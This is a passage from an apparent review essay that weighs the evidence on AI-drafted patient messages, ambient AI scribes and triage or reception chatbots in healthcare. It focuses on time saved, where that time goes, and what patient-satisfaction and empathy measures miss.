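Larger models did better. On the synthetic messages, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS averaged 0.36 on the theme score for symptom questions, where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctor. The average rose to 0.79 when the prompt included a short list of the eight themes a good reply might cover. Another clinician scored 0.80. All three models are now old, so a failure to ask about symptoms looks more like a default that a clinic can change than a limit on what models can do.

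It is harder to tell whether the models ask the right questions. With or without the list, the commercial models' drafts matched only about 7% of the doctor's specific questions about symptoms. Another clinician matched 21% in one of Seegmiller and colleagues' tables and 7% in another, so it isn't clear whether people do any better. The choice of question mattered in an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt sick all the time. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

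The study also provides some evidence on whether models reproduce the gaps in clinical records. After training on 144,000 real exchanges, the small models still asked about symptoms in just 2% of their drafts, as one would expect if such questions were rare in the replies they learned from. The share rose to 29% only after further training that favored replies containing the eight themes over replies without them.

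### What two doctors found in 201 drafts

The Dartmouth team recorded whether a reply asked a question, but not how good the question was. Two primary care doctors at Ohio State University judged this directly when they assessed 201 drafts from Epic's tool, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time (Lee 2025, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*). The drafts answered real messages that the hospital's analysts had chosen for variety, and the analysts had already improved the prompts over several rounds. The doctors looked for strengths and limitations in five areas of communication, and a draft could have both in the same area.

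| Area | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 (43.3%) | 35 (17.4%) |
| Gathering information | 43 (21.4%) | 60 (29.9%) |
| Delivering information | 43 (21.4%) | 89 (44.3%) |
| Setting out next steps | 73 (36.3%) | 39 (19.4%) |
| Responding to emotion | 9 (4.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |

The abstract reports the last limitation in 7 of 201 drafts, but the full results show it in 17 (10 among general messages and 7 among clerical ones), which matches the abstract's figure of 8.5%.

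These drafts did include questions, but often poor ones. Some were redundant, and others focused on a single complaint that wasn't the main clinical issue. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information about donating blood. Another draft agreed to a blood test the patient wanted, when a doctor would first have asked for more history. Some drafts repeated the patient's phrases but missed the point of the question, which gave a false impression of understanding.

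The model could see only details such as the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, or, for clerical messages, recent test results. It couldn't see clinic notes. The two doctors couldn't see the notes either, and they agreed only moderately about which drafts had which faults. Few messages seem to have called for a response to emotion, so the last row is based on at most 26 drafts. Still, two of the six doctors who had piloted the tool dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting it.

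Newer systems may do much better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had produced them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these drafts would need less editing. The Ohio State percentages therefore describe one early product. The Ohio State study's categories will probably stay useful for longer, because they separate things that a single rating combines.

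### Whether warm wording and inquiry come apart

Both clinicians and models can write replies that express empathy but don't ask about symptoms. Of the replies that Dartmouth's clinicians sent, 81% contained empathy and 5% asked about symptoms. A high score for either is therefore poor evidence of the other, whoever wrote the reply.

A reply can be warmly worded without responding to the patient's feelings. The Dartmouth count includes a thank-you as empathy, even if the reply doesn't mention what the patient is feeling. The Ohio State doctors scored politeness and responding to emotion separately. They found that GPT-3.5 was usually polite, but in the few cases that called for a response to emotion, it fell short more often than it succeeded.

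It is less clear whether patients notice when a reply asks them nothing. None of these rating studies showed people the same reply with and without a good question, though the experiment would be cheap. A question might make patients feel that somebody was paying attention, or it might seem like a delay to someone who wanted an answer. If it uncovered a serious problem, patients would benefit however they felt about being asked, but a rating taken straight after reading the reply would be too early to reflect this.

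All these comparisons also cover only the written replies. In the original version of the invented example, the nurse renewed the prescription and then phoned. Her written reply, if she sent one, could have been a single line with no question in it, and a content study would have counted her among the clinicians who didn't ask. Some of the Dartmouth clinicians may also have phoned, since 58% of their replies included some care coordination, a theme that covers promises of later contact. A model that writes a better message than theirs has replaced all of their work only if they weren't going to phone afterward.

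## Usage logs: how much time is saved and where it goes

The electronic record times almost everything a clinician does on screen, though neither it nor a written reply can show whether the clinician also made a phone call. Hospitals use those times to decide whether AI-drafted replies and AI scribes are worth buying. So far, these tools save most users little time, and it is much harder to find out how staff used the time saved.

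### What the record times and what it misses

The software records the time when somebody opens a message, chooses a draft, starts typing or presses send, and researchers use the differences between these times to measure how long each step took. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, did this at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. They measured the time from last opening the patient's message to starting a reply, and from starting the reply to sending it. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied whole working days using Signal, a database that comes with Epic's record software. They took monthly figures for total time in the record, time on documentation and time in the record outside scheduled hours, and scaled them to eight hours of booked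 appointments.

A time stamp shows only that a window was open. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* that a clinician who leaves a note open while doing something else will seem to be documenting. Analysts therefore exclude extreme values, which can change the result. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that an apparent fall in work outside scheduled hours in a Wisconsin trial of a scribe was no longer statistically significant once they excluded the highest 3% of observations.

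These exclusions can also remove relational work. The Groningen team dropped messages that took more than ten minutes to read or more than six to answer, reasonably assuming that something had interrupted the clinician. If the nurse in the invented example had opened the refill request, phoned the woman for fifteen minutes and only then replied, the log would have shown a fifteen-minute reading time with no explanation, and the analysis would have discarded it. In the original version she phoned after closing the message, so the call is missing from the average in both cases.

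### Draft replies: seconds saved and seconds spent reading

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first deployments, a five-week pilot at Stanford. Three later studies were larger or longer. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the New York study covered 75 health professionals and more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (Proctor, Lawton and Sinha, 2025) covers 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties from August 2023 to July 2024. The Groningen study covered 100 clinicians and 919 messages from March to June 2024.

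| Study | Drafts used | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 20% | No change in reading, writing or overall reply time |
| NYU Tandon | 19.4% | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Proctor, Lawton and Sinha | 38% | 23 seconds less per message for support staff, 3 for clinicians |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 58% | Median of 153 seconds for replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft, 171 for those that kept less, 157 without a draft |

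The New York saving of 24 seconds is 7% of the time a reply took, but staff also had to deal with the drafts they didn't use. They used about 19 of every 100 drafts, which would save roughly eight minutes in total. Spending six seconds glancing at each of the other 81 would cancel that saving. The system also wrote drafts for messages that needed no answer. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 80% of messages got no reply. Even the 24 seconds may be an overestimate, because staff chose when to use a draft and may have picked the messages that were easiest to answer.

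In the study by Proctor, Lawton and Sinha, clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did (43% against 33%) but saved only 3 seconds per message, or one minute a day at 20 messages. Support staff would save nearly eight minutes on the same number, enough for a phone call. A likely reason is that clinicians spend most of their time on a message deciding what to advise, and a draft shortens only the typing.

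The Groningen figure of 58% counts every reply that began from a draft, including those where the clinician deleted nearly all of it. Clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording in 227 replies, or 25% of all replies. For those replies, they spent less time writing than colleagues who started from a blank page (74 seconds against 88), but more time before starting to write (53 seconds against 34).

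We can't tell from the log what they were reading in those additional 19 seconds, because both the patient's message and the draft were on the screen. Rereading the message would make them more likely to notice a remark about sleeping in a chair, while checking the draft might make them less likely to notice it.

Some of the time may have gone into longer replies. In Groningen, replies that kept much of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies written from scratch. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 122 physicians in San Diego also sent longer messages, while spending more time reading and as long as before replying. Patients may like longer replies, since very short ones tend to get poor ratings, but the extra words may not include a question about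 the patient's symptoms.

The reported relief may be real even when measured time does not fall. Garcia and colleagues found lower scores for task load and emotional exhaustion, and suggested that editing may be less tiring than writing. Guo and colleagues also found inconsistent time savings and perceived relief across their review. All these deployments date from 2023 and 2024. Current models write better drafts, which should reduce the editing, but whoever is responsible for the answer still has to read both the message and the draft.

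Logs can also make work seem to disappear when it has only moved to other people. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, used AI to label patients' messages so that other staff could deal with some of them before they reached a physician. Over five months in 2023, regional staff resolved 1.5 million of nearly 5 million messages. Physicians' inboxes alone would show a large saving, but the regional staff were doing that work. They may have done it just as well, and faster, though they were less likely to know the patient.

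### Scribe trials: modest savings and larger relief

Comparing visits with and without a scribe can mislead, because clinicians decide when to turn it on. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes an emergency department where doctors used one in 11.2% of eligible encounters, mainly with less seriously ill patients and those who needed no interpreter. Documentation took 28% less time in those encounters, but they were probably simpler to write up anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the software.

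*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial, begun in November 2024, that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or keep their usual methods. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, with a plausible range from 1.8% to 17.2%. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group used its scribe in more than about a third of visits, so regular users may have saved more.

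DAX users nevertheless reported improvements in burnout, task load and exhaustion at least as large as those of Nabla users. Their task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 31.7 for Nabla users. This is hard to explain if the benefit of a scribe comes from the minutes it saves. Perhaps it is easier to listen to someone without having to remember everything for the note. But the doctors knew which group they were in, and their pleasure at getting the software may account for some of the improvement.

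The Wisconsin trial gave Abridge, another scribe, to 66 practitioners in three randomly ordered waves. With outliers removed, they spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight hours of patient care. Their burnout scores fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, but a small rise in professional fulfilment missed the preset threshold. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a third randomised trial, conducted with a small group of children's specialists. The scribe improved their experience and reduced their burnout but made no significant difference to time on notes or after-hours work.

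Rotenstein and colleagues' study of five US academic institutions was not randomised, but it was much larger, with 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe between 2023 and 2025 and 6,772 who did not. Compared with the change among those without a scribe, adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes (10%) per eight hours of appointments, and their total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes. The difference between the two figures may be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as checking notes or answering messages. Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly.

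In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said that savings of this size were unlikely to fully explain the drops in burnout that other studies had found. Clinicians can also overestimate how much time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports that, according to logs, one medical group's frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In a survey, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The discrepancy is more surprising because the survey also included less frequent users, who would be expected to save less. A hospital that planned staffing around the survey would overestimate how much time its clinicians had.

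The combined evidence is still weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rated the certainty of time savings from AI scribes as low. Its pooled estimate was a saving of 0.24 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a large saving to a moderate increase in time. The range of predicted effects on burnout in a new setting also included zero.

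### Whether clinicians look and listen more

A scribe could improve care without saving time if it lets clinicians look at the patient instead of the screen. Usage logs don't capture where clinicians look, so Tan and colleagues had observers sit in on 169 consultations at Singapore General Hospital between December 2024 and May 2025. The nine clinicians they observed were experienced scribe users, and they used the scribe in 78 of the consultations.

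With the scribe, time at the computer fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation instead of 69.6%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8.4 minutes of eye contact per visit with the scribe and 8.0 without, a gain of about 24 seconds. The rest of the increase in the percentage came from slightly shorter visits, but the change in visit length wasn't significant and may be due to chance.

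Eight of the nine clinicians looked at their patients more, so the effect was fairly consistent. But they chose which of their clinic sessions would use the scribe, and they knew somebody was watching. Tan and colleagues conclude that scribes shift effort towards patients rather than enabling faster turnover. The shift towards patients is a fair reading, but the claim about turnover goes too far because the clinics kept their appointment lists unchanged, which gave clinicians little opportunity to see more patients.

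Eye contact is also a proxy, since someone who looks up may still miss a swollen ankle or a face close to tears. In a separate survey, 27 of 39 patients in Singapore agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. Doctors could exclude patients they thought unsuitable for this survey, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis. That was considerate, but it removed some of the people for whom attention matters most.

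Patients in Wisconsin described something closer to relational work. In interviews reported by Afshar and Baumann, they said that clinicians were more present, asked more open-ended questions and talked about more than the complaint that had brought them in. In a conversation like that, a clinician might learn that someone has started sleeping in a chair. However, only 20 of the 856 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually happy with their care or interested in AI. In their own interviews, ten practitioners also described focusing more on the patient.

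In the simulation study *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), documentation took up 36.3% of a primary care visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. The length of the visit didn't change significantly, so about a quarter of it became available for something else. Savings in real clinics have been much smaller, perhaps because clinicians there already postpone some of their notes or use templates.

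Paying more attention to each patient and seeing more patients can also compete for the time an AI scribe saves. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed clinicians in six health systems before they got a scribe and again after 30 days. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, though there was no comparison group. Clinicians reported paying more attention to patients and agreed more strongly that they could fit in another patient if the need was urgent. A manager could use that second finding to justify scheduling more patients, which would take up the time that let clinicians be more attentive.

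### The throughput argument

Topaz and Lipschuetz (2026), in *Prioritizing nurse–patient relationships in the digital transformation of nursing*, ask who owns the time that technology frees, and they expect managers to fill it with more patients. Hospitals often earn more by treating more patients, and their managers track productivity, so a nurse with a spare half hour looks like spare capacity. Managers then plan staffing around the faster pace. Nurses with more patients may make more errors, which lead to new documentation rules and demand for more automation, and the nurses still have no time to sit with patients.

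To prevent this, Topaz and Lipschuetz want hospitals to protect the time formally, in staffing budgets, job descriptions and union contracts, and to measure whether nurses get it. Their article is a discussion paper with no new data, and they warn that busier nurses could lead to further automation without showing that this happens. They also assume a generous amount of released time, citing cuts of 25–50% in charting. One of the larger figures they cite, about 40%, came from 40 nurses working through virtual patient scenarios. If nurses' savings on real wards are closer to the 10% in Rotenstein and colleagues' study, there will be less released time to protect.

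It is still plausible that saved time will go to seeing more patients rather than to listening, as the multitask model predicts, because the number of patients is easier to measure than listening. NHS England has already presented the 47 minutes saved per shift in one pilot as time to see another patient. That can be a good use of the time, since relational work can't begin until someone sees the patient.

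### Where the released time went

Rotenstein and colleagues provide the largest test of this prediction. None of the five institutions required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, so the study shows roughly what happens without that pressure. Adopters delivered 0.49 more visits a week than expected from the trend among their colleagues. This difference is mostly a smaller decline, since unadjusted weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest.

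The additional half visit probably doesn't use up all the time saved. Suppose a clinician has 20 hours of half-hour appointments a week. At the average rate, she would save about 34 minutes a week in the record, and the additional half visit would take about 15 of them. She could spend the other 19 minutes with patients already on her list, on a phone call or with a colleague, or she could go home earlier. The researchers list as a limitation that they did not assess how clinicians reallocated their time.

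The results for separate groups don't fit a simple story in which saved minutes turn into appointments:

| Group | Less documentation, per 8 hours of appointments | Additional visits per week |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 26.9 minutes | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 minutes | 0.67 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 minutes | 1.94 |
| Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 minutes | 1.02 |

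*Estimates from Rotenstein and colleagues.*

Primary care clinicians saved twice as much documentation time as medical specialists but had no clear increase in visits. Their schedules may already have been full, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the two groups might not differ. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants had the biggest rise in visits of any group in the table. They also did about 20 fewer minutes of work outside scheduled hours, so they seem to have used only part of the saved time to see more patients.

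Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found a slightly larger increase of 0.80 visits a week among 698 adopters at the University of California, San Francisco, again with no requirement to see more patients. The two findings aren't independent, because the same university supplied part of Rotenstein and colleagues' data. The small randomised trial among children's specialists found no significant change in billing units, which rise when doctors see more patients or bill for more complex care. The increase in visits looks real but small where hospitals let clinicians decide whether to see more patients, and it could be very different where a hospital sets a quota.

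Hospitals can also profit from a scribe without adding visits. In San Francisco, adopters billed slightly more per visit, and their total increase in billing was worth about $3,044 a year per physician. A fuller note can justify a higher charge, and Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether the doctors had done more for patients, recorded their work more accurately or overcharged. *Policy brief*, a 2025 article on scribes and billing, argues that the business case for scribes increasingly rests on this kind of revenue. If so, a hospital could use the higher charges to pay for its scribes and let clinicians keep the time saved, which would then be funded by whoever pays the bills.

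Most of these studies followed doctors and other clinicians in outpatient clinics, while Topaz and Lipschuetz are mainly concerned with bedside nurses. A clinic doctor who gets a scribe can choose not to add an appointment, but ward nurses don't control how many patients they have. Clinic visit counts are therefore weak evidence about whether automation changes a ward nurse's caseload or her time with each patient. Even in the clinics, few studies recorded where the time went. Tan and colleagues timed what happened inside the consultation, but nobody followed the clinicians for the rest of the day.

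The clearest record of where savings went is financial. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended its AI scribe to 556 practitioners, and the number using virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann report that costs fell by $4.4 million and that the savings funded a $2 million budget cut. The savings didn't pay for more time at the bedside, though the budget cut may be a sensible use of public and patients' money.

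Replacing a human scribe with an AI one does not necessarily save the clinician time either. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* also describes a pilot at another emergency department, where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The software might be welcome to doctors who had been typing their own notes, but it could leave those who had a human scribe with less time for patients.

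## Trials of triage chatbots and automated patient consultations

When a model drafts a reply or writes up a visit, a staff member still reads what the patient wrote or hears what they said. Triage chatbots and automated callers hold the conversation themselves, so if the software misses a remark, there may be nobody else to notice it. Since 2024, several randomised trials have tested such systems on thousands of patients. Patients mostly rated their care higher when software was involved, but the trials measured only part of what staff do in these conversations.

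### What triage staff do in a call

A nurse or call handler starts a triage call by gathering information. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a national study of Dutch out-of-hours centres, explains that the result depends on communication skills as well as clinical knowledge.

Drawing out a caller's story can be hard because callers don't know which details matter. If the woman with heart failure in the invented example had phoned about her tablets, she might not have mentioned the chair, and a nurse would have learned about it only by asking how she was sleeping. The nurse also can't see a swollen ankle over the phone. *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of research on these calls, includes a study of how 12 British nurses made up for the missing visual cues. It also covers research on psychiatric crises that clinicians managed by phone and on people who call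 repeatedly, where hearing distress is a large part of the job.

The nurse then has to judge whether the caller will follow the advice. *Concordance between 8-1-1 HealthLink BC Emergency iDoctor-in-assistance (HEiDi) virtual physician advice*, a study of a Canadian health line, cites research in which callers' actions matched the nurse's advice 62–75% of the time. In Calgary, only 52.3% of callers went to an emergency department when a nurse told them to go immediately. A nurse who hears reluctance can ask about it, and might learn that the caller has nobody to look after the children.

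Somebody also has to arrange the next step, such as booking an appointment or warning a colleague that the patient is coming, and in this work nurses serve the clinic as well as the caller. *Phone triage nurses' assessment of respiratory tract infections* (Lindberg, Rebnord and Høye, 2021) used focus groups with 22 Norwegian nurses and described their position as a tightrope walk between gatekeeping and providing a service. If nurses send too many people with mild coughs to the doctor, sessions get busy and the doctors may make worse decisions.

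### What the usual measures register

Four measures are common for triage chatbots, and each registers some of this work:

| Measure | What it registers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct urgency | Whether the software chose the same category as an expert | Poor questions that happened to lead to the right answer |
| Diversion rate | How many people the software directed away from a doctor | Whether they got better, or turned up somewhere else |
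| Completion | How many people finished the questions | What they left out, and why others gave up |
| Satisfaction | How people felt afterwards | Whether the advice was right, and whether they followed it |

In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) treat triage as sorting patients into categories or ranking them by risk. They warn that simple accuracy is misleading when one category is rare. For example, if 5 callers in 100 have an emergency, a chatbot that never recognises an emergency could still be right 95% of the time. Better statistics fix that problem, but they can't show whether the caller went to hospital.

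A high diversion rate is also hard to interpret. *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status* analysed calls by 35 nurses with the same standardised training in telephone triage. Nurse practitioners, and nurses who felt well prepared, were more likely to close a call without recommending any follow-up. They may have been more skilled or just more confident, and the diversion rate would be the same either way.

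Satisfaction is a useful measure. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (2024) cites studies in which satisfied callers were more likely to follow advice and better communication went with more accurate decisions. The review also reports that staff in primary care call centres can handle about half of calls with self-care advice alone. Those callers may get no other care, so nobody would have a later chance to notice anything the staff missed.

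### A chatbot at the hospital reception desk

*Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024) reports a trial, led by Erping Long and Yulan Nie, of a chatbot that did much of a reception nurse's job. Reception nurses in Chinese hospitals tell patients which department they need, explain procedures and answer simple medical questions. The team first recorded 35,418 of these conversations at ten reception sites in Wuhan and Shenzhen. In about 14% of them, patients and nurses went over the same question repeatedly, and about 7% contained negative emotion. One nurse told a waiting patient that it wouldn't help to keep asking.

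The team used the recordings to build a chatbot that listened through a microphone and answered aloud. They randomly assigned patients at a Shenzhen hospital either to the chatbot, with a nurse as backup, or to a nurse alone. The trial randomised 2,185 people and analysed 2,164, according to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 28 reports by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026).

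| Outcome | Chatbot with nurse backup | Nurse alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Conversations with repeated questions | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Conversations with negative emotion | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Empathy, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Safety, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Factual accuracy, out of 5 | 4.18 | 4.23 |

The differences in safety and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The other gains were substantial. The fall in repeated questions and negative emotion is more convincing than a rating because it describes what happened in the conversation.

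Nurses in the chatbot group stepped in only when the software flagged an answer as uncertain, which the published accuracy figures imply happened in about 36 of 1,080 conversations. The software failed to flag six others that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. The trial therefore mostly tested the chatbot on its own, which makes the patients' ratings more impressive but the six missed answers more worrying.

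The empathy scores partly reflect politeness. When a patient asked where the gastroenterology department was, a nurse gave the area and floor and scored 2 out of 5 for empathy. The chatbot gave the same location, wished the patient a nice day, offered more help and scored 4. In another example, the chatbot answered a request for vaccination with general remarks about local health departments. It scored 2 for factual accuracy and 5 for empathy.

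The supplement to the trial also shows what a nurse could add. A parent reported that a child who had been coughing was now wheezing and struggling to breathe. The nurse suspected asthma, sent them straight to the emergency department and promised to tell the staff there to expect them. The chatbot directed them to the paediatric department on the third floor, and only then added that trouble breathing might need emergency treatment. Another patient asked whether the hospital would reimburse parking. The nurse remembered that the patient had asked about admission earlier and offered a voucher, while the chatbot replied that only inpatients could claim.

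The team picked these cases to illustrate unsafe answers, so they aren't typical. The chatbot was also an early one, whose stock phrases gave January 2022 as its training cutoff. A current model would be much less likely to send the child to the wrong floor. But however capable the model was, the hospital would still have to build a way for it to alert the emergency department and some record of who had already been to the desk.

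Straight after the conversation, patients filled in a questionnaire about whether they had felt friendliness and respect and whether the problem had been resolved. El Arab and colleagues point out that the trial didn't measure later health, response times or the nurses' total workload. The analysis also doesn't seem to account for the same 20 nurses each dealing with many patients, and this omission can make a difference look more certain than it is.

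### Taking the history before the doctor does

A chatbot can also question patients before they see a doctor and give the doctor a summary. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in two busy hospitals in western China, where patients often go to specialists without a referral. Their chatbot, PreA, ran on a small OpenAI model. They randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with staff help or not use it, and analysed results from 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists.

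Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Yet patients who had used PreA rated their doctors as more attentive (3.87 against 3.36 out of 5) and as showing them more regard (4.02 against 3.43). The difference in attentiveness wasn't significant in paediatrics or among people with high incomes. The higher ratings may be because doctors already knew the patients' stories and could respond to them, or because patients knew they had used the new system and were pleased with it.

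The specialists seeing the comparison group knew only each patient's age and sex beforehand. A nurse who took a history and passed it on might have produced the same benefit, but the trial did not test this. The trial does show that the chatbot was much better than what those patients would otherwise have had, which is the more practical comparison in an overcrowded hospital.

Doctors seem to have used some of the time saved to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients a shift, while similar doctors outside it saw 24.8. PreA saved a doctor about 65 seconds per patient, after subtracting the time spent reading summaries. At most two thirds of the doctors' patients had used it, so it would have freed up to about 21 minutes a shift, and the additional patients would have taken about 14 minutes. However, the hospitals didn't choose the participating doctors at random, and faster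 doctors may have been more willing to join. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time in conversation went up.

Tao and colleagues also trained a version of the model on recordings of 515 local consultations. This version copied the doctors' habits, including an unfriendly tone and a tendency to leave out parts of the history, and its score for history-taking fell from 4.56 to 3.86 out of 5. This supports earlier evidence that models can reproduce gaps in ordinary practice.

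A smaller American study measured the relationship in more detail. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), from Google and the hospital, invited patients at a Boston clinic to chat with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. The chat was completed by 100 patients. Questionnaires asked how well AMIE had managed patients' concerns, looked after their welfare and fostered a relationship. Patients were highly satisfied, and doctors found the summaries useful. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, though doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

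This study had no comparison group. A doctor watched every chat by video link, ready to stop it, but never had to. Afterwards the doctor talked with the patient to address worries and correct any errors, and the patient completed the questionnaires only after that conversation. The doctor may therefore have contributed to the high ratings.

A third arrangement puts a nurse between the patient and the model. El Arab and colleagues describe a study of dizziness in which nurses read out the model's questions and typed in standardised versions of the answers. The model's top diagnosis matched the specialist's in 140 of 176 cases, but it missed some conditions that needed urgent treatment. Nobody independently checked how the nurses standardised the patients' answers. If a patient says the room "goes funny", for example, somebody has to find out whether it spins. The study attributes the result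 of that work to the system as a whole.

### Reassurance before surgery

Researchers can measure reassurance by its effect on patients' anxiety before an operation, using a standard questionnaire called the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. In one randomised trial, 100 adults awaiting surgery under general anaesthetic either talked with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or received standard information from anaesthesia nurses. Among the 85 who finished, anxiety fell in the ChatGPT group and stayed about the same in the nurse group. The difference between those changes was statistically significant, but the overall difference in anxiety between the groups was not. Some patients found the chatbot's answers more relevant than the nurses', while others were dissatisfied or had trouble using it.

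Nurses can evidently do a lot to calm patients when they have time to talk. *Impact of an Operating Room Nurse Preoperative Dialogue on Anxiety* (2022) reports a trival in which 35 patients had a semi-structured conversation with a nurse before major abdominal surgery and 35 did not. The median anxiety score before the operation was 40 with the conversation and 61 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. ChatGPT's advantage over nurses giving routine information therefore doesn't show that it reassures people better than a nurse could. Still, that advantage suggests that a hospital whose nurses have time only for routine information could help patients by also offering a chatbot.

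*Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a trial conducted before urological surgery, found that patients' anxiety fell most after they talked with a physician, less after ChatGPT and least after Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot. ChatGPT nevertheless excelled in empathy, so a hospital that picked the most empathetic explanations might have ended up with more anxious patients.

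These benefits may also be brief, though a calmer night before surgery is still worthwhile. In the trial of the nurse's conversation, the two groups had similar levels of anxiety and pain after the operation.

The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes a randomised trial, presented at a 2026 conference, of patients with prostate cancer at a Shanghai hospital. AI-assisted conversations before surgery reduced anxiety and clinicians' workload, and identified concerns that had previously gone unaddressed. It would be useful to know what those concerns were and whether anyone dealt with them.

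### How much depends on the patient

A good nurse can clarify a patient's vague account by rephrasing a question, and so can a chatbot. But patients may still need to know how to start, how to correct a misunderstanding and when to stop. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested whether teaching these skills would help. They randomly assigned people in 11 Chinese provinces, most of them rural, to use a health chatbot either straight away or after watching tutorial videos of 30 seconds or less. The analysis covered 2,113 people.

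People who had the tutorials had conversations that were 22% longer. From the conversations, raters scored their awareness of their own health needs at an average of 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.34 for the others. The same chatbot also got a higher empathy score with them, 4.52 compared with 4.26. The quality of a conversation therefore depends on both sides, and testing a model on complete, well-written cases will overestimate how well it does with people who don't know what to mention.

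People aged 40 and over gained twice as much from the tutorials as younger people, while rural participants gained less than urban ones. The trial had no group that saw a doctor, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to let researchers record them. But participants rated the chatbot as more useful than their usual primary care for understanding their health. For many of them, the realistic alternative to the chatbot was a short visit or no visit at all.

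A clinic that replaces its receptionist with a chatbot may shift some of the work to patients, who have to organise their own story. Li and colleagues' result suggests a clinic can reduce this burden cheaply. In an early pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, most of them older or less literate, so the team added speech recognition.

### Automated calls and services already in use

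There is much less evidence on phone calls, even though much triage and follow-up happens by phone. Only three of the 286 chatbot studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed dealt exclusively with voice.

El Arab and colleagues describe an automated system, already in live use, that phones patients before a medical procedure. It gives approved instructions, records answers, redials patients who don't pick up and passes certain concerns to a nurse. It is not allowed to give advice about medicines. A registered nurse reviewed and signed off every call. The evaluation covered 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients. In the second phase, 24 of 800 calls had a reliability problem.

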